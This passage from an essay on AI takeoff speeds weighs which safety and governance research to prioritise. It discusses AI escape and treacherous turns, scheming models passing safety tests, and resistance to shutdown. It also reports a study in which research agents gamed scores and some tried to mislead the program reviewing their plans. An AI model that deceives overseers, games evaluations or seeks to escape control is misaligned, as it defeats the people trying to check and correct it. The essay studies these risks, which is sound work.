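The figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest Llama 3.1 model has about 14,000 times as many. Outsiders don't know which scaling rule each developer followed. The total is less than a sixth of Ho's estimate, although other researchers have argued that his figure may be ten times too high.

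If the results hold, a few insights produced most of the measured gain, but they gave no team a decisive lead. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI was using it within a year. The Transformer's advantage then grew over several years as companies bought more computers. This is an example of how progress can depend on big ideas and still be gradual and widely shared.

Byrnes reads the same history as support for a sudden takeoff. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, total less than a factor of ten. If so, researchers got close to the best use of their data and hardware quickly, without thousands of person-years of work on a long series of improvements. He expects the same with a new kind of AI. He calls this fairly weak evidence and says he has never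 trained a language model.

As a check, he compares OpenAI's GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a similarly capable model that cost $73. He attributes the 600-fold reduction to cheaper hardware (6 times), better learning algorithms (5 times), more efficient use of the hardware (2.5 times) and better data (8 times). These factors multiply to exactly 600, but he chose them to be plausible and did not measure them separately.

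Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in 2025, guessing that efficiency was rising about fourfold a year. He wrote that companies regularly find small improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes medium ones of 2 times, and occasionally very large ones of 10 times. One tenfold improvement equals nearly thirteen of the small ones compounded, so his description allows for both large and small steps. Byrnes suspects that the estimate counts some hardware gains twice. Amodei has seen far more unpublished research than Byrnes has, but outsiders can't check that research.

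Better data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), from experience and without detailed evidence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also treats the term "algorithmic progress" as something of a misnomer, because it covers improvements in both algorithms and data. This supports Hanson's emphasis on content. Companies have to collect, clean or pay for data in one area after another, so better data is unlikely to cause a sudden leap. Byrnes would answer that a brain-like AI wouldn't depend on such data.

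Fast imitation also makes it harder to keep a lead. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an overall forecast that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls by a factor of 20 each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. At that rate, a developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present ability in a year, though it would take more than four years if the factor were 2. The true rate could be lower than estimated because later developers may tune their models to the tests.

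Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be a recent example of a large step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well steady and accelerating curves predict later results. It finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to these models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, but again a large step did not stay with one company for long, as the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and much of its method four months later.

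### The rationale for mathematical safety theory

MIRI's early research makes most sense if intelligence has a simple core. If a few equations describe how any powerful reasoner should think, a theorem about them could apply to many different machines. A handful of mathematicians could then do much of the necessary work before anyone built such a machine. If intelligence is instead a collection of tuned parts, safety researchers need to experiment on particular systems to find out what goes wrong.

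Decision theory is an example of what MIRI hoped to gain. Suppose two copies of a program must each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 3. A program that treats its copy's choice as fixed will refuse, because refusing earns it one more point whatever the copy does. Both copies therefore refuse and get 1 point each. MIRI's researchers developed theories in which the program recognises that both copies are running the same calculation, so they will choose alike and should cooperate. This problem matters for AI because developers can copy software exactly.

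A second example concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but a real machine has to calculate the millionth digit of pi to find out what it is. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI treated a machine's probabilities as prices in a market, and required that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They proved that an algorithm can meet this condition and that many other desirable properties follow from it. The algorithm is far too slow to use, but the result shows that one short condition can imply a great deal about good reasoning.

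The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubted that such theory would describe real AI. Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, reports that Goertzel suspected any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing resources would be unpredictable to some fundamental degree. Tomasik thought Goertzel was more likely to be right. He expected AGI to be too large and complicated for people to prove it completely safe, and said he would put more resources than MIRI did into approximate methods.

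Tomasik still wanted someone to do MIRI's research, partly because abstract mathematics has had practical uses before, such as in cryptography and the design of government auctions. Few people were doing this research, and if MIRI was right about intelligence, a few insights might achieve more than years of detailed engineering. This resembles the marginal-value argument for preparing for a fast takeoff, which holds that a neglected possibility can deserve work even if it is unlikely. Yudkowsky also argued that clear theories make mistakes easier to find, because colleagues can point to an error in a proof on a whiteboard but can't refute a vague plan to combine several machine-learning methods.

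In 2017 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, described a long-running disagreement between MIRI and Christiano about whether people can align "messy" AI, such as a system trained by gradient descent that nobody understands. MIRI was pessimistic and wanted to build AI on principles people understood. Christiano wanted methods that would work on messy systems, since competition might lead companies to build them anyway. Companies did build them, which makes his research more immediately useful but doesn't show that he was right about whether they can be made safe.

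Richard Ngo questioned the deeper assumption in his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality", asking whether rationality is more like momentum or biological fitness. Momentum has a simple formula, mass times velocity, that works for any ordinary object. Fitness is also a useful idea, but it depends on countless details of an animal's body and surroundings, and there is no short formula for designing a fitter animal. Ngo thought many safety researchers treated rationality like momentum, and he was sceptical of this view. If he is right, theorems about ideal agents may be true but of little use for understanding the AI that companies build.

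MIRI itself has largely moved away from this research. At the end of 2020 it announced that the main research programme it had started in 2017 had mostly failed. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and its team working on the theory of agents left. Its leaders now campaign for an international halt to superintelligence development, because they don't expect alignment research to succeed in time. They gave up hope of finding the necessary theory soon enough, which is different from concluding that none exists.

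Byrnes still thinks people need to solve the central problems in advance. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough, brain-like AI will pursue its goals with callous indifference to whether people live or die. If takeoff goes as he expects, researchers would have little time to experiment on this kind of AI. They also couldn't rely on its help, because he expects that any version good enough to assist with alignment would find inventing superintelligence much easier. However, his theory would be about brains rather than ideal agents, so it could build on a great deal of existing neuroscience.

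### The hazard of finding the principles

Researchers who look for simple principles to make AI safe may also show other people how to build it. Tomasik writes that MIRI prefers theory to building systems partly to avoid speeding up unsafe AI, though he thought MIRI was too small for this to matter much. In 2018 MIRI went further and decided to keep most of its new research private by default.

Byrnes thinks the greatest danger comes from researchers who test new learning algorithms on small models and publish the results. Many say their work makes AI more controllable, robust or interpretable, and he believes they are sincere but mistaken. Once the right algorithm is public, he expects that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence. Secrecy would let a leading group slow down for safety tests, perhaps by some months, but would also prevent most outside researchers from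 studying the risk.

Limits on compute would be much less useful in that case, because inspectors can count large data centres but not gaming cards. They look more useful if progress continues as it has with language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the recent findings as moderate evidence that restricting algorithmic research without restricting compute would be ineffective. Even with no new ideas, more compute would increase the benefit of existing ones. Restricting compute would also limit that benefit.

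Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the type of AI matters too. Opaque, brain-like AI would be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal structure, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But an opaque design may also be harder for an AI to improve, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They conclude that people should perhaps prefer opaque designs, because a slow takeoff looks much better than a fast one.

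Suppose, as before, that the chance of a good outcome is 40 percent in a fast takeoff and 70 percent in a slow one. If opacity lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 to 10 percent, it raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 6 percentage points. The opaque design is then better only if the loss of control lowers that chance by less than 6 points. Nobody can estimate either effect that precisely, so the calculation mainly shows that a moderate loss of control could cancel the benefit.

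Other people who have compared the designs disagree with one another. Bostrom strongly prefers AI with a clear mathematical basis. Tomasik thinks such AI has a wider range of possible outcomes than brain-like AI, both better and worse, partly because it may be more prone to unexpected breakthroughs. He reports that participants in a 2011 workshop thought brain-like AI would be easier to control than mathematical AI that nobody had specifically designed to be safe, but gave both the same 14 percent chance of a good outcome.

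Opacity also probably doesn't slow improvement very much. Nobody fully understands what a language model's parameters do, but developers still improve the models by changing the training program, the data and the amount of compute. An AI could do the same without understanding its own parameters. In Byrnes's brain-like AI, the learned contents would be hard to read, but the training algorithm would be short and easy to change and copy. Such an AI would therefore be hard to control, which worries Cotton-Barratt and Ord, without bringing the slower takeoff they hope for.

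Researchers can reduce the hazard by choosing which principles to look for. Byrnes mainly studies the parts of the brain that give people drives and social instincts, such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than how the cortex learns. An account of why people care about one another might help someone give an AI better motives, and would probably do less to make it more capable.

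## Technical research suited to a slow takeoff

Industry probably won't give equal attention to all the research suited to a slow takeoff. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that people who expect a slow takeoff should look for the parts industry will neglect. The marginal-value argument for fast-takeoff work misses this unevenness because it treats slow-takeoff research as a single large body of work to which anyone working today can add very little.

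In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious beforehand than it is now. People worried about catastrophe therefore do most of the alignment research, and like researchers in most fields, they pick a technical problem and try to solve it. In a slow takeoff, AI has very large effects before it reaches AGI. Many alignment problems appear first in ordinary products, and companies pay people to fix them. Shlegeris describes alignment research done now, in this scenario, as a collaboration across time with those later industry researchers, who will be more numerous but may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead.

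Choosing a project then requires a forecast about other people. Let V be the value of solving a problem, s the chance that a researcher solves it, and q the chance that someone else would have solved it in time anyway. The project is worth roughly

(1 − q) × s × V

Suppose problem A is twice as important as problem B and equally hard. If industry has a 90 percent chance of solving A and a 40 percent chance of solving B, working on B is three times as valuable. If industry's chance of solving A is instead 60 percent, working on A is a third more valuable. Two researchers who agree on every technical question could therefore choose different projects because they disagree about what industry is likely to solve.

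Shlegeris gives the example of several training methods that alignment researchers had proposed years earlier. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it on those inputs. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, a new model learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. Shlegeris came to think that developers would obviously try simple versions of all these methods, since anyone with a capable AI will use it to help check the next one. He summarized this view in a slogan he called slightly exaggerated, "IDA is futurism, not a proposal." He now thought the inventors had contributed by working out the limits of what people would do anyway, though he remained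 unsure whether developers would push the methods that far.

Developers have since adopted some simple versions. OpenAI, for example, has used AI-written critiques to help people notice flaws in a model's answers during training. This is only weak evidence for the forecast, because AI companies employ many people who joined out of concern about catastrophe, and without them the industry might have done less.

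### What companies will fix by themselves

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, invented a story about how industry might learn from a small failure. A company's AI runs restaurant tills. Customers discover that the AI gives them a free meal if they mention a recent break-up. The company loses millions of dollars within days and takes the system down. Months later, its engineers find that the AI learned in training to value tips a hundred times as much as other income, and guilty customers tip well. Safety researchers then cite the case as a warning about AI that is competent but has the wrong goal.

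A commenter on Shlegeris's post doubted that failures would stay this visible. Companies have a strong incentive to fix problems their customers notice, but little incentive to fix the rest. Training on human approval can also teach a system to hide its faults, as with the simulated robot that only seemed to grasp an object. Shlegeris replied that people would still notice slight misalignment in products they used every day, and that small disasters would make the larger danger more obvious. Both could be right about different failures, which suggests that outsiders can add more by studying failures that look like success, since industry will probably deal with those that quickly lose money.

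Another commenter imagined engineers making a self-driving car behave by adding a thousand small patches, none of which would help align a different kind of AI. In the formula, q should measure whether industry will find a solution that still works on more dangerous systems, which is a stricter condition than its products behaving well.

### Two laboratories' assumptions about continuity

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. The company infers that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so it releases models step by step and studies how people use and misuse them. It used to expect a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, researchers could prepare only by treating weak systems with more caution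 than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first declined to release GPT-2.

OpenAI adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says it may have to restrict some future models to trusted users, or release only tools those models have developed. In another essay, OpenAI calls for "extreme caution" and says it will withhold further scaling as needed.

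If AI progress is continuous, that is a stronger reason to study current models than to sell them. A company can learn a lot from systems it keeps in the laboratory, although millions of users will find problems that its own testers miss. OpenAI earns money from releases, so outsiders have reason to examine its claim that releases also help safety. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) asks what OpenAI means by "continuous" and says the company should take responsibility for proving the assumptions behind its plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, considers the assumption of continuity far too strong and thinks several discontinuities have already happened.

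Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. It assumes nothing about calendar time, so if AI automates research, effort could grow quickly enough for ability to rise sharply within months without violating the assumption.

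They consider such acceleration plausible. Whether it happens depends partly on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In their simple model, with a fixed stock of computers and fully automated research, growth is faster than exponential if r is above 1. The best data come from computer chess, where Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates for several other kinds of software were mostly above 1, but too imprecise to establish whether r is above 1.

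Shah and colleagues infer that developers can test their methods as models improve, and need to prepare only for abilities that might appear over the next several increases in scale. For example, they can strengthen the barriers around a model before it can copy itself out. This approach can tolerate surprises that are rare, fairly small and confined to narrow skills. The evidence that abilities improve smoothly is reasonably good for broad averages. One study the paper cites predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within a percentage point, using experiments with a twentieth of the compute. But another found errors of up to 20 points in forecasts of broad test scores for a tenfold increase in compute, so large surprises are still possible.

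Continuity of this kind guarantees that there will be intermediate systems, but researchers may not have enough time to study them. Suppose five generations separate today's AI from a dangerous one. Researchers would have ten years to learn from them if each generation took two years, but only five months if each took one month. On the shorter timeline, they might have to fix each problem before they understood it. DeepMind proposes having AI do much of the safety work so that preparation speeds up too.

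The paper is also useful to anyone trying to apply Shlegeris's argument. It concentrates on methods that developers can quickly add to existing training, because it considers powerful AI by 2030 plausible. It leaves out basic research that might take many years, novel risks from superintelligence, and harms from many people and AI systems interacting. DeepMind may still have people working on these problems, but an outside researcher could reasonably start with them.

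### Thresholds that weaker systems may not reveal

The main objection to learning from current systems is that the lessons may stop applying just when they matter most. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, predicts a "sharp left turn". He expects some AI eventually to generalise so well that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering without much specific training, and he thinks the training that seemed to make it obedient will fail at the same point.

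His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had more surviving descendants, which led humans to evolve hunger and sexual desire. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception and kept enjoying food and sex rather than making reproduction their overriding goal. Similarly, an AI could behave well in training for reasons that stop producing good behaviour once it becomes much more capable.

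Soares expects an AI's abilities to survive this change better than its alignment, because accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal and so many kinds of training teach it. Nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards those of its developers. Almost any goal also gives a capable AI a reason to avoid being shut down, which works against training it to accept shutdown. He imagines that, before the change, a company successfully trains its AI to leave a game when told to, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly, and concludes that alignment is easy.

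Soares admits that this prediction is hard to test in advance. He thinks most of the warning evidence has already appeared, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without a turn, but he doesn't specify the levels.

One reply is that developers can foresee problems and change the training, whereas evolution could not. Soares agrees that this improves people's chances but doesn't find current proposals promising. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than ability. Recognising a good result is often easier than producing one, so an AI might know what people want even in fields where it can't yet provide it. The review ends up mostly pessimistic, and traces part of the disagreement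 to different assumptions about how much the AI acts alone and how much people supervise it. If that diagnosis is right, experience with closely supervised chatbots is weaker evidence about agents that work unsupervised for weeks.

A treacherous turn can also follow from smooth progress in ability. An AI might want to escape its developers' control but try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50 percent. If that chance starts at 5 percent and rises by 5 points with each generation, the first ten generations behave well and the eleventh tries to escape. Researchers might catch the problem earlier by giving weaker models fake opportunities to escape, provided the models don't recognise the test.

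Shah debated this subject with Daniel Filan in 2018. Filan defended what they called security mindset, which here means trusting a system only with a rigorous argument that it is safe, because something may be actively searching for a flaw. Shah thought there wasn't enough time to meet that standard. He argued that in a slow takeoff, the first AI with an unexpected dangerous ability would be the weakest one that could have it, so it would do minor damage. Researchers could then switch it off, write a new test and fix the fault.

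Filan answered that an AI might be trying to pass the tests, and that developers who keep adjusting a system until it passes are also selecting for problems the tests miss. Shah accepted both points but was more hopeful about reading an AI's thoughts. Filan was less sure, because he suspected that even Stalin's inner monologue was mostly about serving his country and helping the workers.

They also disagreed about when to study inner alignment failures, in which training for one goal produces a system that pursues another. Shah expected that if these were a big problem, concrete examples would appear within about five years. He thought work done before then was worth only 10 to 20 percent as much as the same amount of work done afterwards. Filan was sceptical of the numbers. A simple example appeared on roughly that schedule. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported on an AI that had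 learned to play a game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end.

In the meantime, Shah preferred to work on known problems, such as communicating human intentions to neural networks. Language-model companies soon took up that problem, because a chatbot that misunderstands its users is hard to sell. This suggests that his advice is hard to combine with Shlegeris's, because once a problem is concrete enough to study efficiently, it may also be concrete enough for industry to solve.

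### Leaving research to AI

Automated research is another reason to delay some projects. If AI will soon be able to do a year's work in a week, a researcher should consider spending the year on something AI won't be able to do. Ord argued for delay on the assumption that later researchers would know more, and AI researchers might also be much cheaper. Shah and colleagues think AI will ultimately have to do the vast majority of the thinking that safety requires.

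But leaving the work for AI to do later is risky. The AI has to become good enough before the result is needed, people have to be able to tell whether the result is right, and a company has to devote computing power to the work. If each condition independently has an 80 percent chance of being met, there is only about a 50 percent chance that the work gets done in time.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence so far about which work AI can take over. In the study, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten failures out of small open models. The failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth), and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material the model is reading).

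Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program measured how far the method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Raising a score from 40 to 85 percent, for example, closes three quarters of the gap. The agents could not see the test questions or copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

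The agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, their top method also improved scores on a test they had not been targeting. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost all the failures in simulated conversations run by the auditing tool Petri.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, also proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At the study's rates of about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding the training hardware, while one person working for eight hours costs $1,200.

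Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted one design and never saw how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were lucky. The headline figures for deception also exaggerate the difference. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the human figure is an average of six people's methods. The agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

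The agents relied heavily on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one published approach, and removing the literature survey lowered the result from 29 to 21 percent in a single trial. Starting from a researcher's own idea made no measurable difference. The agents therefore seem to need published work more than a supervisor's suggestions, at least on problems that people have already studied closely.

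The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly they resubmitted an unchanged model and hoped for a luckier score, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these 39 attempts became a reported result. The agents often described the cheating openly in their reasoning, so the monitoring might miss much more if a later model tried to hide it.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the Opus model's score on the same kind of Petri audit that produced these figures, so the result is weaker evidence of general improvement. The researchers also did not test whether any of the gains would last through long further training on other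 tasks.

Every success in the study depended on a good measure of the failure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research has no such measure. People have to judge whether an honesty test reveals anything about a much more capable model, or whether a large collection of studies justifies releasing it, and they make systematic mistakes. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes its reviewers don't notice, even if it isn't trying to deceive them.

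Combining evidence is especially risky. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) or harmless, and it takes ten tests. A harmless model always passes, while a scheming one has a 50 percent chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests share a mistaken assumption that would let any schemer pass, the same results leave about a 9 percent chance that the model is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to share more hidden assumptions than human research does, because many copies of one model may produce it.

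### Work that cannot wait

People need to measure new failures before automated researchers can work on them. Some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark, and some may be harmless in present models but dangerous in later ones. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. They also want tools that can turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic scenario that the model won't recognise as a test.

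Before companies rely on AI to judge whether its successor is safe, researchers also need ways to check AI's work on questions that have no clear score. Bowkis and colleagues propose having AI repeat finished research projects that it could not have seen in training, so that reviewers know the right answer. Another proposal is to hide errors in a set of papers and measure how many the reviewers find. Bowkis and colleagues think existing forms of debate won't be enough, because they offer no good way to combine uncertain findings that depend on one another.

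The first automated researchers need particular attention because people have to check them largely without AI they can trust. If each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe, an undetected schemer in the first generation could undermine the safety checks on every later one. Long experiments are also worth starting early, because some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and faster researchers can't shorten that time.

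The case for early work on how training generalises depends on the threshold objection. If Soares is right, then before building a much more capable system, developers would need to know which kinds of good behaviour survive a large increase in ability. Foundational research can take many years to produce results, as Shah and colleagues point out, which is a reason to start it early. It is also the work most at risk from nearsightedness, because nobody knows what kind of AI the theory will have to describe.

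## Work on institutions and society over decades

Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves out harms that arise when many people and AI systems interact. If takeoff lasts for decades, those harms could matter most. No single company would decide how AI turned out, because thousands of firms, government agencies and armies would adopt it for their own purposes. A company has good reason to fix a product that disobeys its customers, but it can't end an arms race or keep a parliament in charge of a state that AI largely runs. Legislatures, courts and diplomats might be able to, and a slow takeoff would give them time to try. This is the main argument for moving effort from technical research to governance, social norms, values and international relations.

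### Tomasik's plan for a gradual transition

Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, expected AI over the next 30 years to develop like the internet or factory automation. People would mostly automate routine processes, and the power would lie in the whole network of software rather than in one robot with its own goals. He borrows an analogy from Hanson. Industry took thousands of inventions and exists in thousands of places, but someone in the year 1000 who knew only that it was coming and involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in a city square. If AI spreads the same way, influencing one laboratory has some value, but not vastly more than influencing other powerful people.

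Tomasik set out a plan in stages. For the first 5 to 10 years, people would work out whether they want human-controlled AI that keeps its goals fixed. Most safety researchers assume they do, but Tomasik's priority is reducing suffering, which he thinks controlled AI could increase. The next 5 to 10 years would go to building relationships with academics and AI developers. Lobbying governments and philanthropists to fund safety research would take another 10 to 20 years. After that, he expected decades of public politics, in which AI safety would become as mainstream as nuclear security and governments might take over much of the work.

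If the stages ran in sequence, the first three would end between 2034 and 2054, though they can overlap. Tomasik could be patient because his median estimate put human-level AI about 90 years away. Politics has moved faster than his plan. Governments held their first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, when people following even the quickest version of the plan would still have been getting to know developers.

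His advice on tactics also assumes plenty of time. He advised against lobbying for restrictions on developers in the short term, since most developers didn't want uncontrolled AI either and safety advocates would need them as allies. He also worried that talking too much with military leaders about advanced AI could help start an arms race, which might multiply funding for unsafe research by 10 or even 100.

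Tomasik scored possible projects out of 10 for people who want to reduce suffering. He gave 3 to studying and improving the technological, economic and political dynamics of takeoff, and 4 to work on controlling AI. He reasoned that many people already watch economic and social trends and that more would start as AI became important. The marginal-value argument therefore applies to institutions too, because one more researcher makes little difference to society, even though society as a whole could determine the outcome.

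### Dafoe's three perspectives

The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, describes three ways to picture advanced AI. Each favours different research.

In the superintelligence perspective, which fits a fast takeoff best, the main danger is an AI agent vastly more capable than people. Researchers should then concentrate on alignment and on making sure the few groups likely to build such an agent have the right expertise and culture. They also need to work out how to stop developers from cutting corners in a race, and how the winner should share control and benefits.

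In the ecology perspective, there are many kinds of AI systems instead of a single agent, and some are more like services or corporations. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes one such world, in which no superintelligence takes over, but digital minds displace people economically and compete until they earn barely enough to survive. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, instead expects many narrow but superhuman services, which he thinks would be easier to build safely.

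Most economists and policy analysts are closer to the third perspective, which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. Even fairly ordinary AI could make surveillance cheaper, reduce the share of income that goes to workers, or change which countries are militarily strong. Dafoe thinks the last two perspectives call for wider collaboration, within AI safety and with social scientists and policymakers, because the risk is spread over many more scenarios.

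He calls many of these dangers structural risks. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, tank warfare, strategic bombing and climate change, but it's hard to name one person whose better judgement would have prevented them. Similarly, suppose AI improved the analysis of undersea sensor data enough for one country to find another's nuclear submarines. The second country could no longer count on being able to retaliate, so in a crisis it would have a reason to strike first. Nobody would have misused the AI, and it would have worked as intended. An alignment researcher could do little about this, while an expert on nuclear deterrence might do quite a lot.

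Structural problems can also make other disasters more likely. If a war between great powers would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 20 percent, then making war 10 percentage points less likely would lower the overall chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Work to prevent war could therefore reduce AI risk substantially, even if it didn't involve AI.

Dafoe favors a diverse portfolio over a single perspective. He points out that even people who worry mainly about superintelligence need to understand the political world in which it would appear. This breadth makes choosing projects harder, since a great many problems in social science become at least a little relevant.

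JP Addison, a programmer in the effective altruism movement, believed for years in a fast, unipolar takeoff, but by 2021 he was at least half-persuaded of a slow, multipolar one. He could list priorities for the first scenario but had mostly worries about the second, and he asked other people what the priorities for it should be.

| | Fast, unipolar takeoff | Slow, multipolar takeoff |
|---|---|---|
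| Leading AI companies | Get them concerned about safety before they are close to AGI | Harder to persuade, as ignoring safety becomes more profitable |
| Alignment research | Solve the problem as rigorously as possible, since there is only one attempt | Rigour seems less necessary, and the problem may be easier |
| Governments | Perhaps get them concerned, in case they nationalise the companies | Private interests may capture them, or AI propaganda may weaken them |

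Byrnes's largest worry about the slow case was a race to the bottom, in which competition pushes everyone to drop precautions. One reader doubted that a slow takeoff would make companies harder to persuade, because small accidents along the way could frighten customers and regulators into demanding safety. Byrnes replied that alignment research remains a top priority in both cases. A company facing competitors might well accept a safety method that adds 1 percent to its costs, but it is much less likely to accept one that needs a hundred times the compute and three more years of testing. Technical research can therefore make governance easier by reducing what governments and companies have to give up.

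### Decades of diffusion

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known argument for treating AI as a general-purpose technology. They write that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They reject treating AI as a separate species, which they say both optimists and pessimists tend to do.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes three stages: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into applications, and people and organisations adopt the applications. Benchmarks mainly measure progress at the first stage. Adoption is much slower, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because firms have to reorganise work and satisfy regulators. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

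The spread of electricity shows how long this can take. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened. They took roughly another 20 years to reach half. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

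Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk and makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal. Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, which has the same title, sorts the proposed measures into four groups: those that protect democratic institutions and civil society, those that build the technical and policy skills that later defences will need, those that would help however AI develops, and those that assume AI stays under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor put open model releases in the last group and accept that such measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For research, their approach favours monitoring, gathering evidence, and studying what goes wrong once people use AI.

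*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 reply to a critic from the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposes nonproliferation, the effort to keep powerful AI in a few hands. It calls this approach brittle because everything depends on one chokepoint. Suppose a single strong barrier fails 10 percent of the time, while each of three weaker barriers fails 40 percent of the time. If the three fail independently, they all fail together only 6.4 percent of the time. But a sufficiently capable AI might get past all three in the same way, which would make them worse than the single strong barrier. Resilience, which relies on several such weaker barriers, therefore works best against many moderate threats and worst against one adversary that can adapt to every barrier.

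The reply also separates the prediction about jobs, which depends on slow adoption, from the argument about misuse, which does not. This distinction matters for choosing research because a criminal who wants to use AI for a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. A person can accept the whole account of slow economic change and still expect dangerous misuse to come early.

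AI companies are another exception because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without outside customers or regulators slowing them down. A fast takeoff would probably start in these companies, so slow adoption elsewhere would be weak evidence against one.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critic, oliviahelens, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she rejects their argument that gradual impacts show AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because impacts that start gradually may not stay gradual. She still thinks some of their policy conclusions may be correct. A legal scholar adds in a Jotwell review that their case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Those laws don't depend on any forecast of takeoff.

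### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that gradual change could end in catastrophe, because economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters and consumers steer these systems deliberately, but much of people's influence on them is unintended. For example, companies pay workers, who spend the money on things they want. In the United States, labour has received around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. Governments that tax those workers benefit from keeping them productive. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do to the population they come from.

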